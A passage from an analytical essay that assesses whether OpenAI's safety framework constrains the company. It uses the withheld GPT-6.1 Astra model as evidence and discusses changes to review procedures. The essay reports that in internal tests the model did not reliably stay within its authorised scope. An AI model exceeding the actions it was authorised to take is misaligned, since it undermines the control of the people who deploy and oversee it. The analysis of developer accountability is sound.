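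### The model OpenAI didn't release

The GPT-6.1 Astra case comes closest to passing the test. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October 2026. In late September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back on safety grounds.

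OpenAI judged that this model wasn't ready and withheld it, which fits its framework's commitment not to deploy until the risk is low enough. No outsider could have overruled OpenAI if it had declared the safeguards sufficient, so its decision is some evidence that the standard constrains the company. Giving up a planned release also looks like a significant sacrifice. OpenAI has announced a rewrite of the framework, but there is no sign that it loosened the text to justify this decision.

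Withholding the successor probably cost OpenAI less than it appears, however. Astra was already on the market, so OpenAI lost only the extra income from a better version. Companies that let an agent work on their systems want it to do only what they authorised, so even a developer with no safety policy might have delayed a model that exceeds its instructions. Releasing it after a summer of incidents would also have been a considerable risk to OpenAI's reputation.

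This puts the decision near the middle row of the first table, where an unbound developer would have withheld the model 60% of the time. Someone who initially saw an even chance that the policy bound OpenAI should become only a little more confident that it did. OpenAI would provide stronger evidence if, during a quiet year, it withheld a model that worked as intended and that customers wanted because the model had crossed a threshold.

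Outsiders also know only that OpenAI withheld this one model, not whether it released others after similar test results.

OpenAI's procedures are still changing. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. But it also wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group. In 2025 it had said, without a "may", that the group reviewed whether safeguards were sufficient and made recommendations. This may not be a real weakening, because the new wording comes from a company post rather than a policy and covers decisions at more stages. Zhu's method would catch this kind of change in a new version of the framework, while an announcement could easily leave it out. If OpenAI finishes the rewrite before it releases GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders will have to compare the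 old and new texts to know which standard the model has met.
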